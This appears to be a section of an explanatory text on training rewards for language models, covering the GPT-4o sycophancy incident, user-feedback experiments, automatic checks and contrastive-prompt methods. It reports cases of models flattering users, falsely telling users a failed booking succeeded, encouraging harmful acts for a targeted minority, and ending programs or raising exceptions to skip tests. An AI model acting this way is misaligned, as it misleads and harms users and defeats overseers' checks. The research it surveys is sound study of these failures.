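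A similar signal contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

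A small change in weights can be enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one, and users' thumbs score the flattering one 0.6 higher. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the candid answer still wins by 0.04. With 30%, it loses by 0.04. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gives none.)

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same signal as the training and was likely to share its bias. No test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

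The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is uncertain how much of this the thumbs caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't compare the update with a version trained without thumbs. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, it is much harder to predict from an answer whether a user will come back later than whether they will press a heart. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before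 launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

### Harm to a few users

An average can hide bad behaviour towards a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same model. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs single answers marked good or bad rather than pairs of answers. After each round of training, the updated model talked to more simulated users, whose ratings became the next training data.

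In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them, despite its earlier safety training.

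Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% proper advice. It could distinguish them because the prompts included background about each user. Harmful answers to the 2% didn't reduce the reward from everyone else, so the model got the highest average reward by treating the two groups differently. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

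Neither of two remedies worked reliably. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, hardly reduced the harmful therapy answers but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

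Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. The experiments show what can happen if some users reward harm and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users reward harm. The GPT-4o update suggests that real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not report that the model targeted particular users.

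### Reactions to questions instead of answers

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use non-experts' reactions as a reward. Their model interviews someone who wants a website, mostly with multiple-choice and ranking questions, and a second model turns the replies into a list of requirements. Users can reply "don't care", and the reward is minus the share of questions that get this reply. Users only have to judge whether a question matters to them, which is easier than judging a finished document.

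Zhou and colleagues measured what share of a hidden list of requirements the finished document met. Training on this reward alone raised that share from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards based on the hidden list raised it to 55.9%. The small gain from the first reward came entirely from the two parts of the document used in training. The average for the other three parts fell from 50.0% to 48.7%, though it rose slightly when GPT-5 wrote the document.

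A language model that had seen the hidden requirements simulated the users, so its replies were probably more consistent than a real person's. A model trained for longer on this reward might also learn to ask about colours and logos, because everyone has an opinion on them, and skip security and backups. The experiment gives encouraging evidence for asking people easier questions, but it doesn't show that optimising for real users' clicks is safe.

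### When a program can check the answer

An automatic check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its final answer in a specified place, and a program compares it with the known result. For a programming problem, a program runs the model's code on test cases. A format check looks for required elements, such as markers around the reasoning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, entirely on automatic checks. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training started from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning on example answers and used GRPO, with 16 outputs for each question. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

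The run produced about 5.3 million outputs, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. Judging every output once would have cost $5.3 million with human judges at $1 per output, or $53,000 with an AI judge at one cent per call. Comparing two numbers costs practically nothing. Running code costs somewhat more, and someone has to supply the known answers and write the tests, but the same answers and tests can check any number of outputs.

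DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. The first reason is plausible, since even the best reward model on RewardBench 2 made some mistakes in mathematics, and a model that produces millions of outputs in training has many chances to exploit them. But the AIME result doesn't show how much worse a reward model would have done, because there was no comparison run.

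The labels themselves are easier to compare. As described in the previous section, GPT-3.5 produced much more accurate mathematics labels when Li and colleagues had it compare final answers with known solutions.

### What the checks leave out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was limited at writing and open questions, and its reasoning was hard to read because it often mixed English and Chinese. Nothing in its reward discouraged the mixing. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

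DeepSeek also went back to reward models for everything a program couldn't check. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that its own DeepSeek-V3 had judged, and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

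Automatic checks resist many of the tricks that work on people and reward models. A longer, more confident or more flattering solution still fails if its final number is wrong. Guessing rarely helps on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but on a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess passes one time in four, so a model can get full reward for bad reasoning.

Programming tests can fail in a worse way, because the model's code may be able to interfere with the test itself. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model had learned to do this while training on programming tasks. Its code sometimes ended the program before all the tests had run, and sometimes raised an exception that made the testing software skip them, so code that didn't solve the problem could pass. A model can also store the expected results of known tests in its code.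 Developers can make both tricks harder by running tests in a separate process that the code can't control and by keeping some tests hidden, but they need to read a sample of the passing programs to find unexpected tricks.

A good automatic check is cheaper than human ranking and covers less, but it is often much more reliable at judging whether an answer is correct, so calling it "weaker" is misleading. The hurried readers in the study by Wen and colleagues often misjudged answers even before RLHF, while a program comparing the model's choice with the known correct one would have made no mistakes. For a poem or a piece of advice, human ranking is more reliable, because an automatic check on format or length measures almost nothing that matters.

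### Labels from a pair of prompts

For qualities that no program can check, a developer can build the preference into the instructions. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), comes from Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*:

1. Write two versions of each prompt that differ in only a few words, for example one that asks for a harmless response and one that asks for a harmful one.
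2. Have the model write one output for each version.
3. Label the output of the good version as preferred, without looking at either.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs, and use it for PPO as in ordinary RLHF.

The labels are free. Labeling the roughly 40,000 conversations in each experiment would have cost about $1,100 with an AI judge, at the illustrative price of $0.028 per pair, and at least $40,000 with human labelers.

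The labels can be quite accurate even if the model follows instructions badly. Suppose the good prompt produces a harmless answer 80% of the time and the bad prompt 30% of the time. The label is then right in 56% of pairs and wrong in 6%. In the other 38%, the answers are both harmless or both harmful. When the answers do differ, the label is right about 90% of the time. By contrast, two answers to the same neutral prompt are often too similar for a weak judge to tell apart.

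Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF, in which the model judges pairs of its own outputs for a single prompt. They used Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to produce the pairs and always trained the smaller one. People scored the results on a scale where 4.5 is a tie and higher scores favour RLCD.

| Model producing the pairs | Task | GPT-4 preferred RLCD | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
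| 7 billion | Harmless replies | 85% | 5.62 |
| 7 billion | Helpful replies | 85% | 5.88 |
| 7 billion | Story outlines | 79% | 5.97 |
| 30 billion | Harmless replies | 60% | 4.71 |
| 30 billion | Helpful replies | 48% | 4.51 |
| 30 billion | Story outlines | 36% | 4.76 |

RLCD had a large advantage with the small model but almost none with the large one. To test whether the labels were responsible, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting outputs but had the model relabel them by judging which was better. GPT-4 preferred the results from the original labels in 76 to 89% of comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter model, but in only 36 to 55% with the 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was evidently better at writing a bad answer on request than at recognising one. Today's judge models are much stronger than either of these, so a developer who can afford one has less reason to use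 RLCD.

The reward models agreed only modestly with human labels. On helpfulness, models trained with RLCD agreed 64 to 67% of the time, and those trained with RLAIF 61 to 66%. On harmlessness, the RLCD models agreed 52 to 56% of the time, and the RLAIF models agreed less often than chance.

One weakness is that the good prompt doesn't always produce the better output, as *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out. That paper adds a second step, which uses a pair of contrasting prompts to score the outputs as well. A simple score of this kind is the difference between an output's log-probabilities under the two prompts:

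$$s(y)=\ln\pi_0(y\mid p_+)-\ln\pi_0(y\mid p_-)$$

Weak-to-strong search compares two small models in the same way. If the model is four times as likely to write an answer under the good prompt $p_+$ as under the bad prompt $p_-$, and each prompt was equally likely to have been used, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance that the answer came from the good prompt. The score therefore measures how typical an answer is of the good prompt, which may differ from how good the answer is. If "harmless" makes the model refuse most requests, even refusals of reasonable requests will score highly. Yang and colleagues keep the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible to limit such side effects.

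### Contrast while the model is writing

A neutral prompt can replace the bad one, and the difference in token probabilities can guide the choice of each token without any training. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this form of guided decoding to make models follow their system prompts more closely. At each step, the model computes token probabilities once with the system prompt and once with a neutral placeholder, and the method favours tokens that the system prompt made more likely.

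Suppose the system prompt asks the model to talk like a pirate. This raises the probability of "Ahoy" from 5% to 20% and lowers that of "Hello" from 50% to 40%, so "Hello" is still more likely. With the paper's contrast weight of 2, the method multiplies each new probability by the square of its ratio to the old one. "Ahoy" scores 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 and "Hello" scores 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.26, so the method picks "Ahoy".

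SyRuP adds a second signal, a small reward network that scores tokens for how well they follow the system prompt. This network needs training on about 65,000 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues tested the two signals separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers from 1 to 5.

| Signal | Preference pairs needed | Score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.25 | 1.00× |
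| Learned reward | 65,000 | 3.43 | 1.04× |
| Contrast | 0 | 3.68 | 2.02× |
| Both | 65,000 | 3.95 | 2.18× |

Contrasting prompts needed no labels and improved the score more than twice as much as the learned reward did, but they doubled the time per token because the model has to run twice. Using both signals improved the score by slightly more than the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to contain different information.

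This doesn't mean that contrast beats learned rewards in general, because SyRuP's reward network is very small. GenARM, whose reward model is a full language model, scored 3.74 after training on the same pairs, slightly above contrast alone. GenARM took 2.8 times as long as unsteered generation and used about twice as much memory as contrast.

The contrast can also be too strong. The score dropped slightly when Kim and colleagues raised its weight from 2 to 3. A more basic limit is that the contrast only amplifies an effect the system prompt already has. If the model doesn't understand an instruction, both sets of probabilities are nearly the same, so the contrast has little effect. If the instruction is bad, the contrast makes the model follow it more faithfully.

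### A user's reply as the contrasting prompt

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts prompts, to learn from users' follow-up messages instead of their clicks. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The method computes the probability of each token in the original answer twice, without and with the complaint added to the prompt. It uses the logarithm of the ratio as that token's advantage in reinforcement learning.

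If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 3%, the comma gets an advantage of ln(0.03/0.6) ≈ −3, and the model becomes less likely to continue past "YES". A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, containing about 50,000 answers that had follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on a set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and programming. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from users' written feedback.

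Most of the gains are small, and the four-model test doesn't compare the method with a reward model trained on human labels. The method also learns from whatever the user writes next, so a user who objects to a correct answer can make the model more likely to agree with them. The training conversations therefore need a check for factual errors users introduce.
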